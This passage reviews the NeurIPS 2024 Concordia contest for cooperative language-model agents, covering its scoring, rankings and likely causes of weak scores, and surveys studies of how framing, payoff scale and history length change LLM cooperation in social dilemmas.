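One conversation from the contest shows a different problem. An entry playing a merchant named Maeve Parsnipvale offered bruised apples to a buyer named Linnea for one and a half coins each, telling her that she had paid two. Linnea thought one coin was enough, and Maeve suggested one and a quarter. Smith and colleagues used a language model to summarise how agents behaved, and its summary praised Maeve's patience and cooperative intent and described the result as a pragmatic agreement.

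If Maeve really paid two coins per apple, she would lose half a coin on each at her first price and three quarters at her second. She would have done better to keep the apples unless they were worth less to her unsold than the price she asked. The two coins may also have been a bluff, or a detail the model made up. A polite and flexible manner doesn't show that a deal benefits both sides, and a summary of tone can miss that a bargainer is selling her goods for too little.

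### What changed between practice and test

The contest had a development phase and an evaluation phase. The development phase ran from 15 September to 15 November 2024, two weeks longer than scheduled. Entrants could submit an agent once every 24 hours and receive an automatic score on a set of public scenarios. The 197 participants made 878 attempts, and 25 teams submitted a final agent by 19 November. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios. The Melting Pot contest had given teams scores on some of its hidden scenarios during development, but the Concordia contest gave them scores only on public ones.

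| | Development phase | Evaluation phase |
|---|---|---|
| Substrates | The five above | The same five |
| Time and place of the story | Public versions | New variations |
| Number of players | Public versions | New variations |
| Partners | Cooperation-oriented players made by the organisers | New players made by the organisers, some of them uncooperative, and the best entries from other teams |

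Entrants to the contest did not know where a test scenario would be set, whom their agent would meet or which character it would play. Smith and colleagues call this a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what place they would have in it. Each character started with its own memories, personality and social position, so an agent had to be able to play a timid villager as well as a brash merchant.

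Most scenarios rewarded cooperation because otherwise the score could not have measured it. In the apple example, the buyer can resell for only 5 coins. If the seller never accepted less than 6, no deal would help both sides, and the most skilful negotiator would do no better than one who walked away at once.

The organisers put uncooperative partners in some of the evaluation scenarios to test whether agents would notice that there was nothing to gain by cooperating. If every partner had been friendly, an agent that cooperated with everyone would have looked as good as one that could defend itself. The organisers asked entrants for agents that could find and carry out cooperative strategies while "minimizing irrational losses".

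Smith and colleagues' account of this is not quite consistent, because they also write that the scenarios in both phases rewarded cooperation and had cooperation-oriented partners. An entrant who expected this had less reason to prepare for hostile partners, and would not have discovered the mistake from practice scores, because the practice partners were cooperation-oriented.

### How new the test was

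The organisers had promised a test on "new social situations not seen during the development phase" in CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from a research centre at MIT. The conference's listing, NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest*, emphasised new co-players in scenarios that entrants could not foresee.

The partners were the newest part of the test. Entrants had not encountered the organisers' held-out players, and nobody could know in advance which rival teams would do best. But the rival agents all ran on Gemma 2 and probably shared some of its patterns of language and reasoning, so good results with them would not show that an agent could deal with a person or with another company's model.

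The reality show's setting was new only in its time and place. The project's release notes list an additional time and place for the show on 25 November, six days after final submissions were due, which is consistent with the organisers having held it back. Moving the same game to another town or decade tests whether an agent depends on particular names and scenery. This is a much smaller change than, for example, presenting the bargaining over fruit as a dispute about rent.

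The organisers had published the code for the contest's environments, so entrants could study the rules of each game. Even the state formation game, released on 19 October, left teams about a month to prepare. A team could write advice for each game into its scaffold, such as never to sell fruit for less than it cost. That advice would work in any town and with any buyer, but would be useless in a negotiation the team had not anticipated. A sixth game, kept secret until the final submissions were in, would have tested whether agents depended on such advice.

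The evaluation phase changed several things at once, so the overfitting that Smith and colleagues suspect is only one possible reason for the lower scores there. Uncooperative partners could have lowered scores even without overfitting, and some participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest. Replaying the public scenarios with only the partners changed, and then with only the setting changed, would have helped separate these explanations.

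## What the Concordia contest found

Agents in the Concordia contest scored an average of 0.426 (standard error 0.005) on the 14 held-out scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 1. Smith and colleagues think this leaves considerable room for progress. Only five of the 25 teams' agents did clearly better than the *rational agent*, a simple preset agent that the organisers ran for comparison.

### What a score of 0.426 means

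Each scenario has its own payoffs, so the organisers could not simply average the raw returns. They rescaled the returns with Melting Pot's formula, but set its bounds to the lowest and highest returns theoretically possible in each scenario, whereas Melting Pot had usually used the returns of real agents.

Using a theoretical maximum avoids relying on an exploiter that may be badly trained, but the maximum may be more than a fair-minded player would earn. In the apple sale from Fruitville, the seller paid 2 coins and the buyer could resell for 5. The seller scores 0 without a sale and 1 by selling at 5, which gains the seller 3 coins and leaves the buyer no profit. A seller who agrees to the midpoint price of 3.5 gains 1.5 coins and scores 0.5.

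The score also depends on the theoretical minimum. If that minimum includes giving the apple away at a loss of 2 coins, the same fair deal scores 3.5/5, or 0.7. An average of 0.426 could therefore be close to fair dealing or well below it, depending on how the organisers set the extremes in each scenario. The average score was above one half in several scenarios and close to 0.9 in one, but in most the agents did relatively poorly. Comparing entries with a baseline agent in the same scenarios is more informative than the overall average.

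### Five clear improvements on the baseline

Smith and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each entry's scores differed from the rational agent's. They gave each scenario its own starting level so that an easy scenario wouldn't make an entry look skilful. Five entries did significantly better than the rational agent, and the rest did about as well or significantly worse.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 summary, *Concordia Contest*, 15 submissions beat the best of the organisers' preset agents. This is compatible with the count of five. The rational agent is sixteenth of 26 in the organisers' main ranking, so 15 entries are above it, but some only barely. The entry just above it has a rating of 1480 to its 1477, and the two just below have 1476. Five is the better count of scaffolds that brought a reliable gain, because the data cannot distinguish the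 other entries above the baseline from luck.

### Which situations lowered the scores

Before the contest began, the organisers tagged each substrate with the abilities they expected it to demand, so they could not choose tags to fit the results. They then estimated how much an agent's expected score changes when a scenario has a given tag.

| Tag | What the situation demands | Substrates with the tag | Lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 points |
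|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Convincing others by argument | Reality show, pub coordination, labour, state formation | Yes |
| Convention following | Adopting norms that emerge during play | Reality show | Yes |
| Negotiation | Reaching a good outcome by talking | Haggling, state formation | Yes |
| Discouraging antisocial behaviour | Noticing and sanctioning uncooperative acts | Reality show, labour | Yes |
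| Coordination | Matching one's choices to other people's | Pub coordination | Yes |
| Calculation | Working out payoffs | Reality show, haggling, labour | Not among the five |
| Hidden information | Deciding without facts that others have | Pub coordination | Not among the five |
| Social networks | Handling friendships and other ties | Pub coordination | Not among the five |

The analysis used a *beta regression*, which suits scores between 0 and 1. It adds and subtracts effects on the *log-odds* of a score *s*, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), so its predictions never leave that range. The same negative effect therefore lowers a middling score more than a high one. For example, a tag that subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds lowers a score of 0.43 to 0.29, but lowers a score of 0.90 only to 0.83.

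Smith and colleagues see the negative effects as a sign that the contest tested cooperation as intended, since situations that demand more cooperative ability should be harder. However, the table shows that the tags do little to separate one effect from another. If every scenario has the tags of its substrate, haggling is the only game without the persuasion tag, and the persuasion effect would compare haggling with four games that differ from it in many other ways. The pub game is the only one with the tags for coordination, hidden information and social networks, so no amount of data from these five games could distinguish their effects. Five games provide only five average scores, which are too few to estimate eight separate effects. The remaining information must come from the *prior*, the model's starting assumptions about how large the effects are likely to be.

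Smith and colleagues also estimated ability profiles, using the method that Tešić and colleagues applied to the Melting Pot contest. Persuasion was the main ability that set the top entries apart from the rational agent, and the lowest-scoring entries were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The profiles depend on the same tags and on markers for each substrate and for resident or visitor mode. For some entries, the model predicted scores less accurately than the entry's own average did, and the organisers published profiles only for entries whose scores it predicted reasonably well.

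### How the agents failed

Smith and colleagues gave the game logs to a language model to find out what went wrong in the conversations. The model summarised the strategy in each entrant's code, judged whether the agent had followed it, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 on ten traits such as fairness, empathy and consistency. The common failures were drifting from the task, making selfish choices, and losing track of the goal partway through. Smith and colleagues often attribute these failures to the underlying model, Gemma 2.

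Agents with better ratings tended to earn more, but the language model's summaries could be favorable even without a good deal, as the one of Maeve Parsnipvale's apple sale suggested. In another haggling scenario, an agent playing Ivy Mossheart offered a fruit seller three coins and seven pence, called it a fair price for both of them and never got a deal. The summary still described her as having strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent.

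In one conversation from the state formation game, an agent showed a more useful kind of persistence by keeping track of its goal, which many agents failed to do. Ella, an elder seeking an alliance against raiders, faced a dismissive counterpart and a discussion that had turned to cultural exchange, and she brought it back to joint patrols and defence.

Twenty teams answered a survey after the contest. Fourteen felt held back by limited computing resources, and many had trouble with the contest's software, but the toughest obstacle was the model's own behaviour and reasoning. Entrants often found that an agent said one thing and did another. In the reality show, an agent might promise to cooperate and then defect, not as a planned deception but because the model had lost track of what it had said. Its partner could not tell this from a lie, and a reciprocating partner would retaliate either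 way.

The survey also suggests that a high rank took more than a good idea about cooperation. Final rank, where a lower number is better, had a correlation of −0.95 with self-rated skill with open-source code and +0.20 with self-rated knowledge of game theory. These figures are weak evidence because they come from at most twenty people rating themselves. But the library entrants had to use changed during the contest, so some of the difference between scaffolds may reflect how well their makers handled the software.

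Two teams built agents meant to recognise their own side, an approach close to the one that had succeeded in the Melting Pot contest. Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them. Sherlock looked for possible colluders and changed its strategy if it found none. They finished twentieth and twenty-third. Melting Pot's winners could give their agents a fixed routine of movements as a signal. Copies may have been harder to recognise in Concordia, where every character has its own name and history and all the agents ran on the same model.

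### Ranking by rating and by election

The organisers' main ranking used *Elo ratings*, which chess federations use to rank players. If two agents have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first agent's expected share of wins is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

After each result, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result is more surprising. Most entries did not meet each other in the evaluation phase, so a "win" there presumably means scoring higher than the other entry in the same scenario.

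The entry MegaMind led the evaluation phase with a rating of 1588. By the standard formula, it should beat the second entry (1577) about 52% of the time, the rational agent (1477) about 65% and the last entry (1412) about 73%. The field was therefore fairly close, and the differences between neighbouring places mean little.

An Elo rating is a single number, so it cannot represent a circle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Smith and colleagues therefore also ranked the entries by election, treating the tasks as voters that rank the entries. They used three voting rules:

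- *Copeland's method* gives an entry one point for every rival it beats in a majority vote, and half a point for a tie.
- *Ranked pairs* takes the pairwise results in order, starting with the largest majority, and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted.
- *Iterative maximal lotteries* looks for a set of probabilities over the entries that no single rival would beat on average. Entries in that set come first, and the method then removes them and repeats the search.

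Another ranking, which Smith and colleagues call experimental, treats each run of a scenario as its own election instead of combining the runs first.

| Agent | Elo | Iterative maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Each run as an election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 2 (tied) |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Super Agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 (tied) |
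| Taehun Cha's agent | 4 | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 13 |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 (tied) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 15 (tied) | 14 (tied) | 14 | 16 (tied) |

Smith and colleagues write that the same three agents were strongest under every ranking method, but in their tables only MegaMind is in the top three of all five rankings. They also write that Taehun Cha's agent was never among the top five during evaluation, though the tables place it fourth by Elo, fourth by maximal lotteries and joint second by Copeland's method. The tables are the better guide, and in them the order of the leading agents depends heavily on how one combines the results.

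### The reversal in cross-play

The leading entries then played each other in *cross-play*, meaning games between agents from different makers. Smith and colleagues write that the top six entries advanced, but their tables list the top five by Elo and the rational agent as finalists, and omit the entry ranked sixth.

MegaMind, first in the evaluation phase, came last of the six finalists by Elo, with a rating of 1433. Cha's agent, which had been fourth, won with 1561. Ratings from the two phases are not directly comparable, because Elo only rates an agent relative to the others in its pool. Both pools average 1500, but the finalists were a stronger group than the full field. If their strengths relative to one another had stayed the same, each finalist's rating would have dropped by about 56 points. The third column below subtracts this drop from the evaluation ratings.

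| Agent | Elo in evaluation | Elo expected in the final if the gaps stayed the same | Elo in the final | Place by Elo | Place by all three voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taehun Cha's agent | 1564 | 1508 | 1561 | 1 | 1 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1521 | 1538 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 1562 | 1506 | 1533 | 3 | 3 |
| Super Agent | 1566 | 1510 | 1476 | 4 | 5 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1421 | 1459 | 5 | 6 |
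| MegaMind | 1588 | 1532 | 1433 | 6 | 4 |

MegaMind's real decline was therefore about 99 points rather than 155, which is still large. Its expected win rate against Cha's agent fell from about 53% under the evaluation ratings to about 32% under the final ratings.

How badly MegaMind did depends on the ranking method. By Elo it finished below a baseline it had beaten easily, but all three voting rules put it fourth, ahead of Super Agent and the rational agent. Cha's agent came first under every method. Copeland's method gave it five points out of five, so it beat each of the other finalists by majority.

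The entrants' descriptions suggest an explanation. MegaMind chose among several "expert" personalities to best counter its opponents. Cha's agent weighed an action's expected reward against the common ground between the agents, according to his laboratory's announcement, *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024*. Countering an opponent may work well against the organisers' ready-made characters but badly against rivals that adapt, while looking for common ground may work with both.

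There is little evidence for this. Fluffyagent, which came second, built a model of the other agents and reasoned about it with game theory. The Loss Aversion Agent, in third place, gave each action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the smallest expected loss. Neither description mentions common ground. Nobody tested the finalists with parts of their scaffolds removed, so the contest cannot show which parts mattered.

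Luck could also explain some of the change. The winner among 25 closely matched entries was probably lucky as well as good, and its advantage should shrink when it plays again. But losing that luck should only have put MegaMind back among the other leaders, not at the bottom by Elo. The final ratings were published without margins of error, so it is hard to say how surprising the result is. Still, the best agent with one set of partners was no better than fourth of six with another, even though all of those partners ran on the same language model.

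### Overfitting, a weak model or a noisy game master

There are three competing explanations for the weak scores, and each predicts something different.

The first possible explanation is overfitting, which Smith and colleagues suspect. If they are right, the low scores would not show a limit on how well language models can cooperate. Overfitting would explain why several entrants' scores fell after practice, though they give no figures for the drops. If it is the cause, heavily tuned entries should have lost the most, and the rational agent, which no entrant tuned, should have lost much less.

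The baseline would also show how much harder the hidden scenarios were. For example, if the rational agent's score fell from 0.45 on the practice scenarios to 0.40 on the hidden ones, and an entry's fell from 0.55 to 0.42, the greater difficulty would account for 0.05 of the entry's 0.13 drop. The remaining 0.08 would suggest overfitting.

An agent can also score lower in the test without having learned anything specific to the practice scenarios. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of its agent, with a true average of 0.43, and chance moves each practice score by about 0.05 in either direction. The highest of the 20 practice scores will typically be about 0.52, so if the team enters that version, it can expect a drop of about 0.09 in the test. Teams told the organisers that the public leaderboard was volatile, and some aimed for consistency instead of high scores, so chance probably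 moved the practice scores a good deal.

The second explanation is that Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, was too weak for the task. If so, scores should be low in practice as well as in the test, and errors should have little to do with the story or the partner, such as forgetting a goal or contradicting a promise. The reported failures fit this well, and Smith and colleagues add that the model sometimes produced no meaningful output. But a weak model does not explain a drop between the two phases, unless the change of evaluation model that entrants complained about lowered scores partway through.

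The model's weakness also affects the characters an agent tries to persuade, because a language model plays them too. If they lose track of the conversation, a good argument has no effect, so a low persuasion score may be due to their confusion rather than the agent's argument.

Finally, the language models behind the game master and the scoring may have misread what happened. Random mistakes would change the rankings from run to run, and the rankings did change. Cha's agent was fourth by Elo but thirteenth when every run counted as its own election. But random mistakes largely cancel out in an average over many runs, and the small standard error suggests that the 0.426 was not due to chance. To lower the average, the mistakes would have to be biased toward lower scores. For example, if the game master often failed to notice that two merchants had agreed on a price, both would lose the gain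 from the sale, and every agent's score would fall, including the rational agent's.

Three reruns of the same entries would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Public and hidden scenarios on the same model | Same scenarios, stronger model for the players only | Same scenarios, better game master only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Tuned entries lose much more on the hidden scenarios than the rational agent does | The gap between public and hidden scenarios remains | The gap remains |
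| Weak model | Scores are low on both | Scores rise on both | Scores change little |
| Game master's mistakes | Scores are low on both if the mistakes lean one way | Scores rise only a little | Scores rise, or rankings become steadier |

The three explanations can all be true, and the contest does not show how much each contributed. The evidence for a weak model is the most direct, because it comes from the game logs as well as from the entrants. Only overfitting readily explains a drop after practice, but the new and sometimes uncooperative partners could also have caused it.

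### What a stronger model might change

The organisers tested only one model because of computing costs. They have published the scenarios and the entrants' agents, so a rerun is possible, but nobody appears to have published one with a stronger model. Vezhnevets and Leibo (2025), in *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*, announced a redesigned version of Concordia in August 2025 and did not mention a rerun. The redesign replaced some of the parts used to build agents, so anyone repeating the contest would probably have to use the older version or adapt the entries. NeurIPS hosted another contest for language-model agents in 2025, but it used different games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the word game Codenames.

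Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that being more capable does not make a model more cooperative. They had six language models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and the recent models consistently defected when they played only once. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, by Tewolde, reports an average score of 0.072 on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means full cooperation. The only model that sometimes cooperated was GPT-4o, an older one.

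Cooperation rose to 0.587 when the same players met repeatedly. It was 0.321 when players met new partners each round and could see those partners' recent records, and it fell to 0.227 when they could also see the records of the partners' earlier partners. Tewolde suggests that long histories may be hard for the models to interpret, and that explicit agreements are easier. Cooperation was 0.801 with contracts that moved points between players according to their actions.

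Unlike the contest, these experiments used short numerical games, and the models played without scaffolds built by entrants who wanted them to cooperate. But the results change what the weak-model explanation predicts. A stronger model would probably make fewer muddled choices in Concordia, such as selling apples at a loss or forgetting an alliance. It might also be better at working out that defecting scores higher in a round of the prisoner's dilemma with no later consequences. A rerun with a stronger model would therefore have to report cooperation rates as well as agents' own scores. Without one, the contest's results apply only to scaffolds built around Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

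## How untrained language models react when a game is reworded

The Concordia organisers changed the partners, place and time of a story together, so their results don't show the effect of wording alone. Other researchers have given language models the same game in different presentations and compared the choices. Here "untrained" only means that nobody fine-tuned the models to cooperate. Their reactions are a baseline for any training experiment. If a model's cooperation rate already moves by 40 points when the story changes, a 40-point move after training could also come from a change in the story.

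### The same dilemma with a moral story

Lorè and Heydari reported in 2023 that the relationship between the players in a story strongly affects how much language models cooperate. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, followed this up with a test called MoralSim, which uses the prisoner's dilemma and the *public goods game*. In a public goods game, each of *N* players receives an endowment *E* and decides how much of it, *c*, to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor *a*, which lies between 1 and *N*, and splits the result equally. Player *i* ends up with

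payoff = *E* − *cᵢ* + *a*(*c*₁ + … + *c*_N) / *N*

Suppose two players have 10 coins each and the factor is 1.5. If both contribute everything, each ends up with 15 coins. If neither contributes, each keeps 10. If only one contributes, that player ends up with 7.5 and the other with 17.5. Keeping one's coins while sharing in other people's contributions is called *free-riding*, and it always earns the individual more.

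Backmann and colleagues wrote a neutral version of each game and three versions with moral stakes. In one, two partners in a joint venture have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, two rival makers of language models choose whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. In the third, two companies choose between a cheap household cleaner that harms the environment and a safe one.

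The privacy story still contains a prisoner's dilemma. If 100 new users arrive in a month, the companies get 50 each when both respect privacy. A company that violates privacy alone gets 75 and leaves its rival 25. If both do it, watchdogs notice, only 60 users sign up, and each company gets 30. (Because 75 and 25 add up to twice 50, taking turns to violate privacy is as profitable as respecting it, so the game just misses the third condition in Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma.)

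Nine models played these games against a partner that always cooperated and a partner that always defected. The prompts gave the models no explicit goal. The score was the share of cooperative moves or, in the public goods game, the average share of the endowment that the model contributed. All nine models cooperated more in the moral stories than in the neutral versions, but the size of the increase varied widely.

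| Model | Cooperation in neutral version (%) | Cooperation in moral stories (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 | +48.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 | +43.5 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 | +26.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 | +21.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 | +17.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 | +14.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 7.9 | +7.9 |

Most models cooperated most in the contract story and least in the privacy story. This order is morally odd, because breaking the contract hurts only the other player, while the other two stories have innocent victims. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the players' relationship also matters, since they are partners in the contract story and competitors in the others.

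To check whether plain rephrasing had any effect, they also wrote three paraphrases of the prompt for each of two set-ups and ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on them. The cooperation score differed from the original by an average of 1.8 points. So these models reacted strongly to a new story but hardly at all to a paraphrase of the same one, although the check covered only two models and two of the 32 set-ups.

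A moral story also gives the player a new reason to cooperate, such as sparing users harm. The new wording may therefore have changed the game, as in the story of the shared flat, and GPT-4o's 48-point change could be a sensible response to a different game.

### The same game in larger and smaller numbers

Multiplying every payoff by the same number should not change the choices of a player who cares only about payoffs. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma told as a police interrogation, in which players try to keep their penalties low. A player who defects gets a penalty of 0 against a cooperator and 6 against a defector. A player who cooperates gets 2 and 10. Defecting therefore lowers a player's penalty by 2 or 4, and multiplying every penalty by λ changes those differences to 2λ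 and 4λ, so defecting remains the better choice.

Han and colleagues used ten values of λ from 0.01 to 1000. Five commercial models each played ten-round games against copies of themselves, in five languages, for a total of 10,000 games.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale (%) | Highest (%) | Swing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 91.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 68.0 | 24.3 |
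| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2 | 87.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9 | 49.4 | 9.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1 | 45.2 | 8.1 |

The highest of ten averages would exceed the lowest by chance alone, so the team shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the swing each time. Every model's real swing was larger than almost all of the shuffled ones. But the models didn't all move in the same direction, so the average over all five swung by only 15 points and hid most of Grok's change.

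The largest changes came at small scales, where the penalties are decimals such as 0.02. Models may process decimals differently from whole numbers, or the story and instructions may influence them more when the numbers are tiny. Han and colleagues list these and other possible causes, but their experiment can't distinguish between them.

Each prompt also contained either the line "You are cooperative" or the line "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, and GPT-5.4 Nano barely reacted to the line, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish. One possible reason is that the game is set in a police interrogation, where a cooperative suspect is one who talks to the police, which counts as defection in the game. Whatever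 the cause, a scaffold that tells a model to be cooperative may make it defect more.

The Arabic and Chinese prompts were also inconsistent, because they described the numbers as penalties but stated the goal as maximising a reward. A model that took the numbers as rewards would choose the cooperative option every time out of self-interest, since 10 is more than 6 and 2 is more than 0. Comparisons between languages are therefore unreliable, but the effect of scale within each language remains, because the wording stayed the same at every scale.

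Han and colleagues also found that all five models repeated their own previous move more than they responded to their partner's, and that Qwen was slightly more likely to cooperate after its partner had defected. The cooperation rate in such games is therefore a poor measure of reciprocity.

### Familiar names with unfamiliar payoffs

Language models' pretraining data includes a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model might play it well by recalling that text. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* by changing the names of the moves, the payoffs, or both. Their prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1 and lasted 16 rounds. One variant kept these payoffs but called the moves "stag" and "hare". Another kept the original names but used the payoffs of a stag hunt, where mutual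 cooperation earns 6 points and defecting on a cooperator earns 4.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 cooperated with copies of themselves in all 16 rounds of the original game, scoring 64 points each. In the stag hunt, they almost always scored the maximum of 96. Georgousis and colleagues take this as evidence that the models noticed the new incentives.

Tit-for-tat, which ignores payoffs, would have earned the same 64 and 96. In the original game, it would also earn 31 points against a partner that always defects, and these models earned about 30. Against a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating, tit-for-tat would earn 56 and defecting in every round would earn 64. The models earned 52 to 55 with the plainest prompt. Their results are therefore just as consistent with a habit of copying the partner.

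The captions of two tables in the paper by Georgousis and colleagues are probably swapped. The table labeled as the names-only variant gives 96 points to many models playing copies of themselves. That is impossible with the original payoffs, because 16 rounds of mutual cooperation earn 64 points, and a player can reach 96 only by exploiting a partner who always cooperates. The table labeled as the variant with both changes has scores of 64 in the same places.

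If so, the finding that stronger models cope with new names still holds. When only the names changed, the score of Mistral Large, the least stable model, fell from 61 to 53 points against a copy of itself with the plainest prompt. But the claim that changing names and payoffs together was hardest for the models is wrong for this game. With stag hunt payoffs, Mistral Large averaged 66 points when the moves had their old names and 96 when they were called "stag" and "hare". A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning gave a similar result, but a third style of prompt did not. This is weak evidence that familiar names helped the model find the right strategy, since the averages come from five runs and vary a lot.

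Rock-paper-scissors offered a clearer test of memorization. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stakes whenever rock met paper. The best strategy is then to play scissors three fifths of the time and rock and paper one fifth each. Someone who plays each move a third of the time loses an average of two thirds of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper. Many of the models still played close to equal thirds, the textbook strategy for the ordinary game.

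### Longer histories and less cooperation

Experimenters also decide how many past rounds a prompt includes. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied this from none to the last 80 while keeping the payoffs and partners the same. Seven models each played copies of themselves in four social dilemmas of up to 500 rounds, with instructions to aim for long-term reward.

The team used two games besides the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the *traveler's dilemma*, two players each name a price. Both receive the lower price, with a bonus for the player who named it and a penalty for the other. Both do well if both name the highest price, but each gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

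Very short histories of past rounds helped cooperation, but longer ones reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Game theorists usually expect memory to help, because players can't reward or punish what they don't remember. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of its moves when given the last two rounds and in 21% when given the last 80. In the ten combinations where longer histories didn't reduce cooperation, it stayed at 95% or more.

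To test whether the length or the content of the history had reduced cooperation, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of the trust game in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. Past defections in the history apparently led to new ones. Written reasoning often strengthened this effect. In the game where reasoning made the most difference, Llama 3.3 cooperated in every move when it gave only its decision but in 7% of moves when it reasoned first.

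The team then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small model, on reasoning from the public goods game alone. They selected examples for their reasoning about future rounds, regardless of the move chosen, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. They compared the model before and after training in all four games.

| Game | Last 2 rounds: before (%) | Last 2 rounds: after (%) | Last 80 rounds: before (%) | Last 80 rounds: after (%) |
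|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (training game) | 74.9 | 99.9 | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25.2 | 71.0 | 16.6 | 95.9 |
| Trust game | 37.8 | 92.1 | 34.8 | 100.0 |

The "before" columns show that, with short histories, the untrained model already had a rate of 97% in the prisoner's dilemma, so reaching 100% after training on other games is weak evidence of transfer. The trust game and the traveler's dilemma give stronger evidence because the gains there were large. Those gains weren't entirely reliable, since at some history lengths between an eighth and a quarter of the traveler's dilemma runs still collapsed into low prices.

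The tuned model and its copies almost always cooperated with each other, although the cooperative move had a different name in the traveler's dilemma than in training, and the names in the prisoner's dilemma never appeared in training. So the model had not simply learned to pick a label. But it might have learned to cooperate whatever its partner does. Since it played only copies of itself, these games can't show how it would treat a defector.

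### Newer models start from defection

Mistral-7B already cooperated fairly often in two of these games before its training. Many newer models don't, including those that Tewolde and colleagues tested in one-shot dilemmas, except GPT-4o. Even GPT-4o made the cooperative move only about half the time in most of the games and free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

One explanation is that developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer. Tewolde and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which found that these reasoning models cooperate less and often free-ride in public goods games. But in Tewolde and colleagues' own tests, models without such reasoning also defected, including Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off. They speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text written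 by reasoning models.

Reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the results of the other experiments either. In Georgousis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated with a copy of itself in every round whether or not its reasoning mode was on, and its successor Claude Sonnet 4 mostly defected in both modes. In MoralSim's neutral games, the reasoning model o3-mini cooperated as much as GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, cooperated much less than either.

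Some of the difference between studies comes from their prompts. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, Liu and colleagues asked for long-term reward, and Backmann and colleagues set no goal. A model told to maximise its own points is right to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so its defection doesn't show that it would behave selfishly without that instruction.

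The change still matters for interpreting older training results. If fine-tuning raised an older model's cooperation rate from 50% to 90%, it may have mostly strengthened an existing habit. The same training may have much less effect on a newer model that starts near zero and has no such habit. But cooperation in a held-out game is easier to credit to training if the model never cooperated there before.

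### Separating transfer from framing

Framing can make a training method look better or worse than it is. Suppose researchers train a model on a prisoner's dilemma with a plain payoff table, then test it on the same payoffs in two stories, one about business partners with a contract and one about rival firms. The figures below are invented.

| Wording | Cooperation before training (%) | Cooperation after training (%) | Gain (points) |
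|---|---|---|---|
| Plain payoff table (training) | 20 | 90 | +70 |
| Partners with a contract | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Rival firms | 5 | 40 | +35 |

Training carried over better to the story about rival firms than to the contract story. The rival story discouraged cooperation, but half of the gain from training still appeared there. The contract story made the model cooperative before any training, and training added almost nothing. Researchers who measured only the trained model would conclude the opposite, because it cooperated more under the contract story (75%) than under the rival story (40%).

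The control is therefore to run every rewording on the model before and after training and compare the gains. The two runs must otherwise match, including in their partners, payoff sizes, history length and instructions about goals, since each of these affected cooperation in the experiments above.

The comparison also needs enough games. If each rate comes from 100 independent one-round games, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7. The 5-point gain in the contract story could then easily be due to chance. If the untrained model already cooperates almost every time under a wording, that wording is a poor test of transfer because there is little room for a gain.

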